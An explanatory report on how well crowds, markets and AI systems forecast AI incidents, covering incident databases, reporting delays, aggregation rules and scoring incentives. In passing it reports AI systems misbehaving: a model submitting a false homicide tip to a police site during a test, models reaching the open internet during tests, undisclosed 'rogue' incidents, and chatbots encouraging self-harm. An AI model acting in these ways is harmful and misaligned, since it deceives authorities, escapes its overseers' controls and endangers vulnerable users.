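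The OECD total rose from about 19,051, when the latest entry was dated November 14, 2026, to about 19,565, when the latest was dated December 2. That is about 29 new entries a day, while the AI Incident Database has added about two a day since August. The OECD figure includes hazards, but a gap that large mostly reflects differences in how the entries are collected. A question about "the number of AI incidents" therefore can't be answered unless it specifies a database.

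Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Incident 1828 covers three separate events in which a safety-testing firm's AI agents interacted with the staff and website of Epoch AI. In other cases, databases list related events separately, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) warns. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarized harm to large groups of users, so the estimated number of cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

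Governments have begun to require companies to report AI incidents, but they mostly don't publish the reports. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities, and requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's SB-53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover only the most serious incidents at a handful of leading developers, and neither requires that the public be informed. The EU's deadlines run from two to 15 days, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), so regulators may quickly learn of incidents that forecasters never hear about.

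Self-driving cars are the main exception, because California makes every company that tests them on public roads report collisions. Researchers can divide the collisions by the miles driven. A forecasting question about those collisions would have a dependable answer.

### What the records miss

Both databases depend on the news, which favors stories that are new, emotional or deadly. *Scheming in the wild* argues that technical failures in which nobody dies are therefore less likely to appear. Slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and that almost all of those come from articles in English. Famous companies probably get extra attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than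 any company registered with the US securities regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. But OpenAI's huge number of users would produce a high count even if its products were unusually safe.

A count of recorded incidents is roughly the product of how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm and what share of those harms people record. If use doubles, harm per use falls by a third and the share recorded rises by half, the count doubles even though the products have become safer. Forecasting the count therefore largely means forecasting adoption and press coverage.

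Coverage can also rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual mishaps become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect is much stronger. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The database's figures for earlier years are also still being updated, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which late reports make cyberattacks in recent years look less frequent than they were. A well-written forecasting question about a count therefore has to specify the date on which the count will be checked.

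### What luck alone would produce

The simplest baseline for a count of incidents is the Poisson distribution. It describes events that happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the average is λ per quarter, the chance of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

and the standard deviation is the square root of λ.

*AI Incident Roundup* lists 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 108 for the next three months (Atherton, 2026). The entry numbers imply another 109 for February to April 2026. If quarterly counts vary only by chance around their average of 106, their standard deviation should be about 10, the square root of that average, and 95% of quarters should fall between about 86 and 127. Someone with no other information could have forecast that range for May to July.

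The actual count, according to Atherton, was 148. If incidents occurred at a steady average rate of 106 per quarter, a count that high would happen by chance about once in 14,000 quarters. That average comes from only three quarters, but even after allowing for this, the probability is below one in 1,000. Any crowd forecast from 107 to 189 would have been closer to the actual count than the baseline of 106.

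But the jump is weak evidence that AI did more harm that quarter. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reporting. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election had prompted a search for earlier cases there, and 15 of the 148 entries are about Kosovo. Only 41 of the first 122 entries on the list have dates within those three months, and one dates from January 2020.

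Editorial projects like this and disclosures in batches both break the Poisson assumption that entries arrive independently. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes six incidents disclosed together, and four more followed in October. If incidents always came in groups of four, the range expected from luck would be twice as wide. Media attention can also cause entries to cluster, because a dramatic case can lead reporters to look for others like it.

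The four quarterly counts appear to have roughly that much extra variation. Their variance is 454 and their mean is about 117, whereas the two are equal in a Poisson process. Widening the range accordingly gives about 75 to 158, which would include the 148. Four quarters are too few to estimate this well, and some of the variation is probably due to growth. Abraham and colleagues' monthly counts of self-driving incidents were much closer to Poisson, with a variance of 0.75 and a mean of 0.62.

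Growth in the number of entries gives a crowd a chance to beat the baseline. The database added 210 entries between the end of July and November 16, a pace of about 179 per quarter. A forecast of no change from 148 would have missed that pace by about 31. Booth (2026) reports in *Time* that the database's incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Applying that rate to the 101 entries from a year earlier gives 152, which is hardly better. A crowd that had noticed the new disclosures from AI labs, or the database's backlog, could have beaten both forecasts by predicting about 180. It would also have needed a wide range, because a narrow range around the wrong number scores badly.

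Severe incidents suit yes-or-no forecasts. If they follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of at least one in a period is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number in that period. For a type of accident that happens on average once every five years, λ is 0.05 per quarter and the chance is just under 5%. If such an accident occurs in 5% of quarters, always forecasting 5% gives an average Brier score of 0.0475.

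Even a crowd with real knowledge would find it hard to beat that baseline by much. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 14% in one quarter out of four and 2% in the others, and a crowd always knows which kind of quarter is coming. Its average Brier score would be 0.0448, only about 6% less error than the baseline. It would take around 570 quarterly questions to distinguish this improvement clearly from luck. A crowd that said 20% every time because the subject is frightening would score 0.07, nearly 50% more error than the baseline, so alarm can worsen a crowd's score far more than insight improves it.

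### A false tip in Philadelphia

During a test on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form saying it might have information about a case, according to Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. Anthropic published its account two days later, 83 days after the incident.

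Suppose a forecasting site had asked in early July whether an AI system would send false information to a police website by August 31. The question would have resolved "no" on the public evidence, although the incident had happened. A forecast of 90% would have received a Brier score of 0.81 and a forecast of 2% a nearly perfect 0.0004, even though the 90% forecast was more accurate. Reopening the question in October would correct this case, but platforms rarely revisit resolved questions, and reopening can't help when an incident never becomes public.

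The delay was not unusually long. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI found or disclosed two incidents it rated "critical" only months after they happened. Abraham and colleagues calculated an average reporting delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents.

If reporting delays average 170 days, and an incident that is not yet public has the same chance of coming out each day, only about 23% of a quarter's incidents would be public on its last day. Keeping the question open for another six months would raise that to about 74%. A few very late reports may inflate the 170-day average, so the true shares could be higher. Even so, a question that closes on the last day of the period it covers will miss many of that period's incidents.

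Question writers can avoid the mismatch between what happens and what becomes public by asking only about public reports, as in "Will a company or news outlet report by December 31 that...?" That question has a clear answer, but a good forecast may show more skill at predicting what journalists and company lawyers will do than at predicting AI.

### Almost no scored forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a score for an online community's forecasts of AI incidents or misuse, on Metaculus, Manifold or elsewhere. The closest results are the AI Digest respondents' forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings, which concern a company's judgment of its models rather than actual events.

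Manifold has several open questions about AI incidents, but few people trade on them. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* had 26 traders and stood at 25% for an incident causing over $100 million in damage in 2026. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* had six traders and stood at 73%. That forecast can't be scored until the end of 2035 unless the answer turns out to be "yes" sooner.

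The market's 25% is hard to compare with a base rate, because the base rate depends on the year the count starts. If no such incident happened before 2026, the rule of succession, a formula for estimating base rates, gives a probability of 1 in 5 counting from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and 1 in 16 counting from 2012. The market's forecast looks reasonable compared with the first figure but too high compared with the second.

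Other Manifold users have argued about what it means for AI to cause an incident. The market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* also counts an incident with 100 deaths. Its users discussed whether the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, in which a faulty software update crashed millions of computers, would have counted if ChatGPT had written the bug. One commenter was reluctant to blame the AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. The market's creator planned to cancel any year that had only borderline cases. Canceling is fair to traders, but it removes the hardest cases from the record, and these may become the norm as people and AI systems write code together.

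On another market, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, a trader objected that nothing would meet the requirement for a "directly and unambiguously" AI-caused incident, so the result would reveal more about the person deciding it. Real-money markets also have trouble with wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists a market on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit among its contested outcomes, and whether AI caused a billion-dollar loss is much harder to judge.

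### Alarm and the hantavirus market

Without scored AI forecasts, the best available example of how crowds judge a rare danger is a prediction market about disease. In early May 2026, after reports of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, Polymarket traders put a 19% chance on the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year. By June 1 the price was 5%, and traders had exchanged about $14 million. An infectious-disease researcher quoted in Scientific American called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". The epidemiologist Bill Hanage suggested that anxiety left over from COVID-19 might explain the trading, and that the price is some indication of the public's mood.

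The fall in price is weak evidence that 19% was too high. A fair price of 19% will fall to 5% or lower about 85% of the time, because most events priced at 19% never happen and their prices drop toward zero. The experts' opinions are better evidence of alarm, though they commented after the first shock had passed.

This was also a large market, so thin trading can't explain the price. At 19%, a bet against a pandemic cost about 81 cents and would have paid a dollar by the end of the year, a return of 23% in eight months. The crowd may have overreacted to the news at that point. Either few traders were confident enough to take the bet, or frightened buyers kept arriving. By June, at 5%, the same bet earned about 5% in seven months, which is little reward for tying up the money. Traders may therefore leave the price of a rare event a few points too high, and 5% could reflect a true chance of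 2% or 3%.

Crowds also miss real dangers. Asterisk describes a December 2021 Kalshi market on whether Germany's COVID cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending December 28. The market price implied a 3% chance a week before the Omicron variant hit, but cases did exceed 35,000. Kalshi's COVID markets averaged only $8,000 in trades at the time. Asterisk concludes that markets can help people monitor a danger already in the headlines but are not good at detecting new ones. For AI, that suggests prices will rise after a company announces a batch of incidents, when they are least useful as a warning. A fair test would record the prices of AI incident contracts on the day of each alarming story and a month later, and score both against what happened.

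### People who can change the answer

Someone who bets on an accident may be able to cause it. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI agent sends a false report to a government website by December, and shares cost 5 cents. If there are enough shares for sale, $500 buys 10,000 of them, and the buyer can collect $10,000 by telling an agent to send the false report. A rule against deliberate acts would help only if somebody could prove intent. Contracts on damage too large for one person to cause are safer, but those events are the rarest, so forecasts of them are the hardest to score.

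Counting contracts are easier to manipulate, and doing so doesn't require harming anyone. A bettor who needs 120 new entries in the AI Incident Database could search old newspapers for genuine cases that no one had submitted. Twenty additional entries would raise the total by about two standard deviations under the Poisson baseline. The bettor could submit them anonymously, since Mengesha and colleagues found that 934 of 5,866 submissions had no name attached. Editors could reject the submissions or leave them in the queue, but their own work also affects the count. The search for old cases in Kosovo alone added one and a half standard deviations to its quarter's total. The OECD's automated monitor is harder for one person to influence, though a software change would also alter its count, as may have happened when it switched to language models in November 2024.

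AI companies have more influence than any bettor over how a question about incidents resolves, because they often learn of an incident first. They can delay the announcement, describe the incident as a minor fault, or choose not to look for incidents at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the scan found four models that had reached the open internet during tests built by the same outside partner. A company that had searched only a thousand transcripts would probably have found none and looked safer.

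Forecasts about a named company should therefore account for how thoroughly it looks for incidents and how much it discloses. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab's agents will break into an outside system this year, a 50% chance that the lab will notice if they do, and a 40% chance that it will then announce the incident before the question's deadline. If the question depends on the announcement, the forecast should be 12%. If the lab hires more investigators and promises prompt disclosure, the last two chances might rise to 90% each and the forecast to 49%, with no change in how the agents behave. A crowd that interpreted the higher forecast as growing danger would be penalizing the lab for better detection and disclosure.

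Employees who know of an undisclosed incident could also trade on it, as some insiders allegedly have on product launches. A company has less control over when outside reports appear, such as police records or a customer's complaint, so questions that can be resolved with these reports depend less on the company's decisions.

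## Combining forecasts from people and AI systems

A crowd's forecast combines many individual forecasts using an aggregation rule. The choice of rule can improve or ruin the crowd's score even if the individual forecasts stay the same. AI forecasters make that choice harder because they now join human crowds as well as competing with them.

### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, which scores 0.09. The gap of 0.027 equals the variance of the three forecasts, (0.2² + 0² + 0.2²) / 3, and this holds for any set of forecasts:

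mean individual Brier score = Brier score of the average + variance of the forecasts

If the event had not happened, the individual forecasts would have scored 0.517 on average and the average forecast would have scored 0.49, so the gap is the same. Whatever the outcome, the average forecast scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and its advantage is largest when they disagree.

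The guarantee is limited because it compares the average with the typical member, not the best one. The person who said 90% did much better than the group. Averaging also helps people who know nothing, since their random guesses cancel out and leave a safe forecast near 50%.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) measured the gain from averaging several runs of an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 questions, a single run scored 0.118 and the average of ten runs scored 0.114 (lower is better). On a larger set of questions, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

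### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Imagine that a popular rumor shifts everybody's forecast by the same amount, typically 10 percentage points, and that each person's own misjudgment adds a random error of about 20 points. For n people, the expected squared distance between the average forecast and the true probability is

0.1² + 0.2² / n

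That comes to 0.05 for one person, 0.014 for ten and 0.01 for a million. In this example, a million people do no better than five people with independent errors would, because 0.05 / 5 is also 0.01. This could explain why Open Philanthropy found that questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts in the Metaculus AI tournament.

Good forecasters appear to share an error about AI progress. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would still have given about 5%.

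Errors in opposite directions do cancel, which is how the AI Digest survey's median on FrontierMath came out almost exactly right.

### Six answers from the same five forecasts

Suppose five people forecast whether a lab will release a model by June. In order of posting, they say 20%, 10%, 30%, 20% and 90%. The table shows six ways to combine these forecasts, where p is one person's probability and w is that person's weight.

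| Rule | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Σp / n | 34% |
| Median | The middle forecast after sorting | 20% |
| Average of log-odds | L = (1/n) × Σ ln(p / (1 − p)), then 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) | 33% |
| Median weighted by recency | Weights of 1 to 5 from oldest to newest, then the point where half the weight lies below | 30% |
| Mean weighted by track record | Σ(w × p) / Σw, with triple weight for the last person | 50% |
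| Extremized log-odds | Multiply L by 2 before converting back | 19% |

The best rule depends on why the last person said 90%. If the lab has just announced a date, the older forecasts are out of date and newer ones should count more. If the last person has an excellent record, it makes sense to give their forecast extra weight. If the 90% was a joke or a typo, the median is safest.

The rules also differ in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the last person had said 99%, the median would stay at 20%, the mean would rise to 36%, and the average of log-odds would rise to 44%. A single forecast of 100% would bring the log-odds average to 100%, whatever everyone else forecast.

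Medians seem to help most when some members of the crowd are careless. Alur and colleagues compared the median and mean of earlier human forecasts for the same 498 questions. With about 49 members of the public answering each question, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159 (lower is better). With about eight superforecasters per question, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. An open forum probably resembles the first group more than the second.

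Weighting forecasters by track record is attractive in principle, but the weights must be estimated from past questions. With only 20 questions per person, the weights will partly reflect luck, and giving most of the weight to one lucky forecaster loses the benefit of averaging.

### When extremizing pays

Extremizing means pushing a combined probability away from 50%. For a single probability, the formula is the one Le used to correct market prices, with an exponent d in place of the slope:

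extremized probability = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)

With an exponent of 2, a forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.024. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to 0.714, so the possible loss is more than three times the possible gain. The change improves the average score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than about 77% of the time.

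An average of forecasts can easily be underconfident, because it ignores how much separate evidence lies behind it. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that justifies 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds of 7 to 3 by themselves and get 49 to 9, or 84.5%. If both people had read the same article, the right answer would still be 70%. In this simple case, the best exponent to apply to the average odds therefore ranges from 1, when everyone has the same evidence, to the number of people, when no one's evidence overlaps.

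The usual extremizing formula can push forecasts of rare events in the wrong direction. Suppose a kind of accident happens in 10% of years, and two people with separate evidence each forecast a 20% chance. Combining their evidence gives 36%. Extremizing 20% with an exponent of 2 gives 6%, which is below the base rate, because the formula lowers any forecast under 50%. A better rule for AI incidents would push forecasts away from the base rate rather than from 50%.

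Alur and colleagues cut their system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.1085 by extremizing the average log-odds with an exponent of about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work. A closely related correction lowered the score to 0.1076, but it helped less when they tuned it on a different set of questions. They attribute the need for correction to language models' tendency to hedge, such as forecasting 60% when 85% would be right. Superforecasters' combined forecasts also improved when extremized with an exponent of about 1.7, so a comparison that extremizes only the AI's forecasts is unfair to the people.

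Extremizing makes a forecast worse when the crowd leans the wrong way. In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and extremizing with an exponent of 2 would have lowered that to 0.06%. Anyone who extremizes forecasts of AI progress assumes that the crowd is broadly right but underconfident, and on several benchmarks that assumption was false.

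### The intelligence agencies' tournament

The best-known test of these methods was a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Several research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world affairs, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won so clearly that IARPA dropped the other groups after two years.

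The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some worked alone and others in online teams, and some received a short training course in probability. After each year, the project moved roughly the top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". To combine the forecasts, it gave extra weight to recent ones and to people with good records, then extremized the result by moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

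*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than luck would produce. Extremizing helped ordinary forecasters a lot and elite teams much less, as one would expect if teammates had already shared their evidence.

The finding about teams is the most secure because the project assigned people at random. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls this the strongest randomized evidence known to the company, though the company grew out of the project and sells forecasts by superforecasters. The benefit of selection is harder to measure because superforecasters also got better teammates and a flattering title, so their later accuracy reflects more than the talent that got them selected.

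An informal community could copy the weighting and extremizing without changing its membership. Copying the teams would be harder because their members worked on the same questions for months and could challenge one another's reasoning. IARPA's questions were mostly about politics and settled within about a year, so the tournament provides no direct evidence about forecasting AI.

### Metaculus's weighted aggregate

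Metaculus used to calculate a second forecast alongside its Community Prediction. A model adjusted each user's forecasts for habits such as overconfidence and gave more weight to users with better records. According to figures from 2023, this second forecast was much more accurate than the community median on AI questions.

| Questions | Time of forecast | Community median | Weighted aggregate | Number of questions |
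| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | At resolution | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| AI | One year before | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |
| All subjects | At resolution | 0.092 | 0.087 | 1,710 |
| All subjects | One year before | 0.145 | 0.111 | 334 |

The weighted aggregate had 58% less error than the median on AI forecasts made a year ahead. If that result is reliable, the community had useful knowledge about AI that the median did not reflect.

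But 13 questions is a very small sample. If the median put 90% on the wrong answer on three of them and the weighted aggregate put only 10% on it, those three alone would more than account for the gap. The weighted aggregate also scored better a year ahead than at resolution, even though forecasters know more near the end, so the questions that stayed open for a year must have been easier for it. Metaculus's own analysis of 64 AI questions found a smaller advantage.

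Metaculus may also have tuned the model's weights on a set that included these questions. If so, the weights already reflected some of the answers, and the aggregate would score worse on new questions. The published figures don't show whether this happened. The larger sample suggests a real but modest gain, as expected from a method that corrects consistent errors.

Metaculus appears to have stopped using the weighted aggregate, and its 2026 reports use the Community Prediction for comparison. Researchers could still repeat the test, because Metaculus offers to share data on request. A fair test would fit the weights on questions that settled before some date and score the aggregate only on later ones.

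### Professionals against bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has also run contests, now called FutureEval, between its professional forecasters and AI bots built by outside developers and its own staff. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions on subjects from petrol prices to AI companies. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it together, but the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. Each team's forecast on yes-or-no questions was the median of its members' answers.

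Metaculus chose the ten bots by ranking all the bots on a separate set of questions, so that lucky results on those questions could not inflate the team's score.

The head-to-head score on a question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts Wilson's figures into the probability the bots would have given to an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

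| Round | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

Chance could easily explain the tiny summer gap, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal. In the spring, plausible scores ranged from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The change since 2025 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

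The professionals still looked stronger individually. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. They also did better than the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but the bot team won several of the others by large margins.

Large teams of bots did worse than small ones. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2, but scores declined with more than ten bots and leveled off at a team size of about 50. Averaging still beat the typical bot, as it must mathematically, but the typical bot in a large team was weak.

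The large team was probably also less varied than its size suggests. More than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring were Metaculus's own, which ran the same prompt on different models. Among the outside developers who answered a survey, the top ten all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Because these developers relied mostly on one model, their bots are likely to share its mistakes.

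### Parity on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters, based on two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions ask where a published series, such as a share price, will go next, and "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. A system from Cassi was the first named AI system to score higher than the superforecasters' median on the market questions. In early results on the dataset questions, 17 AI submissions scored higher than the superforecasters' median.

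On the combined ranking, the institute found no significant difference between superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41), two xAI systems (p = 0.16 and 0.15) or a Google DeepMind system (p = 0.14). Each p-value comes from a test of whether the AI is worse, and a high value can result from a small sample as easily as from equal accuracy. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

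Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered only once, in July 2024, working mostly alone and with little chance to update. That removed the teamwork that helped them in the IARPA tournament. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier results, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), made the opposite complaint, that the paper compared one model with the median of a crowd. This complaint is weaker now because the leading systems combine several models. Good Judgment's objection will apply until the institute finishes the new round with superforecasters that it planned for the autumn of 2026.

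Both sides also saw the market price. In *The copier line*, ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best systems use, but the comparison shows how much of an AI's apparent skill can come from a human crowd. People used the price too, and one superforecaster's explanation described a price of 36% as "about right".

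Alur and colleagues' AI easily beat a sample of the public but did worse than people betting money. On one set of 498 questions, the AI scored 0.108 (lower is better), superforecasters 0.111 and the surveyed public 0.145. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from active betting markets, the market price scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126.

In a live test on 64 markets that had not yet closed, the AI scored slightly better than the market price (0.100 against 0.111), but the sample was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The live test matters because the other tests used past events, and the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information from after the forecast date.

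Open contests show a similar pattern. According to de Neufville, who works with the company Preseen, a Preseen AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in that contest, and also 33rd among the 54 regulars who answered most of the questions. The bot therefore outscored most participants but did worse than the typical regular.

### What people still add

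The most direct evidence that people's forecasts add something to an AI's comes from combining the two. On the 1,610 market questions, Alur and colleagues found that the best mixture gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market price and one-third to the AI. It scored 0.106, compared with 0.111 for the price alone and 0.126 for the AI alone (lower is better). These questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. On a smaller set of 76 easier questions, adding the price to the AI's forecast made the forecast slightly worse.

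A market price is also no longer a purely human forecast, because some of the traders are now programs. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a company founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it, so the story is weak evidence of how well such systems usually do.

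Good Judgment argues that people add the confidence to disagree with a market. Its main example is the Federal Reserve's decision of September 2025, when superforecasters held at 100% for an interest rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the Financial Times dipped below 90%. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse, and a forecaster who says 100% too often will eventually be penalized far more. A better example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when markets swung toward expecting no further rate rises and superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. They were right, though Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has good reason to choose its best cases.

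De Neufville used to think AI could not match skilled people on social and political questions, but now considers human judgment less important. People often rely on judgment because proper research would take too long, and an AI can do a week of that research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. AI systems still sometimes fail to read ordinary web pages, misapply probability or miss connections, though people also make the last two mistakes.

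People probably keep a larger advantage where there is little data. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters noted that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps an AI. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash would be if a certain party won an election. A question like "If this lab releases its model openly, will a serious misuse follow?" is conditional and has little data behind it.

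Neither group can claim much special insight into AI. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems had reached rough parity with the baseline by July 2026. The superforecasters were closest but still expected the milestone too late, even though the question was about their own profession.

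### When the crowd asks the same chatbot

Online forecasters can now ask a chatbot before they answer. This may make each of them more accurate but the crowd less accurate.

If 100 people make independent errors of about 20 percentage points each, their average will typically be about 2 points from the true probability. If 60 of them instead copy one chatbot that typically misses by 10 points, they halve their own errors, but the crowd's average now typically misses by about 6 points because their shared error doesn't cancel out. The median does even worse, typically missing by 10 points, because more than half of the crowd gives the chatbot's number and the other 40 answers don't affect the result.

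But people in real crowds often share errors from the start, which can reverse the result. If all 100 people are off by about 10 points in the same direction, because they read the same headlines or feel the same enthusiasm, their average is also off by about 10 points, and adding more people like them wouldn't help. If 60 of them copied a chatbot with an unrelated error of the same size, the average would typically be off by about 7 points instead. A community of AI enthusiasts might therefore benefit from consulting a model whose forecasts aren't skewed by the same enthusiasm.

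It is hard to tell whether the chatbot's error is unrelated to the forum's. Language models learn from what people write, and a model with web search may retrieve the same news that forum members read, or the forum's own posts. Spiro's test for copying on Metaculus was too weak to settle this, and its questions dated from when models were much less capable and people had less reason to copy them.

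A site can limit the damage if it knows who used which model. In the first example, it could average the 40 independent people separately and treat the 60 copies as a single forecast. Giving the people's average ten times the weight of the chatbot's forecast would reduce the typical error to about 3 points. But few sites ask, and many users would not remember how much a chatbot had influenced them. A simpler approach is to collect one forecast before the user sees any AI answer and another afterwards, which would also show whether the chatbot helped.

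Some bot developers already choose models that make different mistakes. The best openly available bot in the spring contest came 11th and combines several leading models. It includes xAI's Grok partly because Grok's forecasts have a low correlation with the others', even though Grok may be no more accurate.

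## Scoring rules and incentives that reward honest forecasts

Combining forecasts works best when people report what they believe, but a site's rewards can discourage this. The standard safeguard is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Upvotes don't create this incentive, and even a proper rule can lose its effect when a site adds a prize for first place or lets people choose which questions to answer.

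### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose someone thinks an event has probability p but reports r. If they are right about p, their average Brier score will be

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise. Since lower Brier scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

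If a linear score replaces the Brier score, forecasters earn as many points as the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance and reports r expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) points, or 0.3 + 0.4r. This rises with r, so their best report is 100%.

| Report from someone who believes 70% | Expected linear score (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
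| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A forecaster trying to maximize a linear score would say 100% whether they believed 55% or 95%, so readers couldn't tell a hunch from near-certainty. Metaculus gives the example of rolling a six on a die, where a forecast of 5% scores better on average under a linear rule than the true probability of about 17%.

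The Brier score penalizes small exaggerations mildly, though. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 80% worsens their expected score by only 0.01, so even a modest outside reward for sounding certain can outweigh the penalty.

### Upvotes, followers and boldness

Upvotes usually arrive before anyone knows the outcome, so they depend on whether readers like a forecast rather than whether it was right. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, measured what Twitter users liked during the 2012 baseball playoffs. They collected over a billion tweets, picked out 1.6 million predictions and rated the confidence of each by its verb. For example, "destroy" counted as confident but "beat" did not.

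Among amateurs who claimed expertise, predicting every game correctly was associated with about 7% more popularity, and consistent confidence with almost 20% more. For professionals, the figures were 3.5% and almost 17%.

If the two effects are additive, an amateur who is 70% sure of each pick and right 70% of the time gains about 5% in popularity from accuracy, however the tweets are worded, and almost 20% from bold wording. As with the linear score, the best strategy is to sound certain, even for someone who is only 51% sure. The researchers controlled for account age and similar factors, but this wasn't an experiment, and some people may have become bolder because they were already popular. Baseball fans and readers of an AI forum may also want different things.

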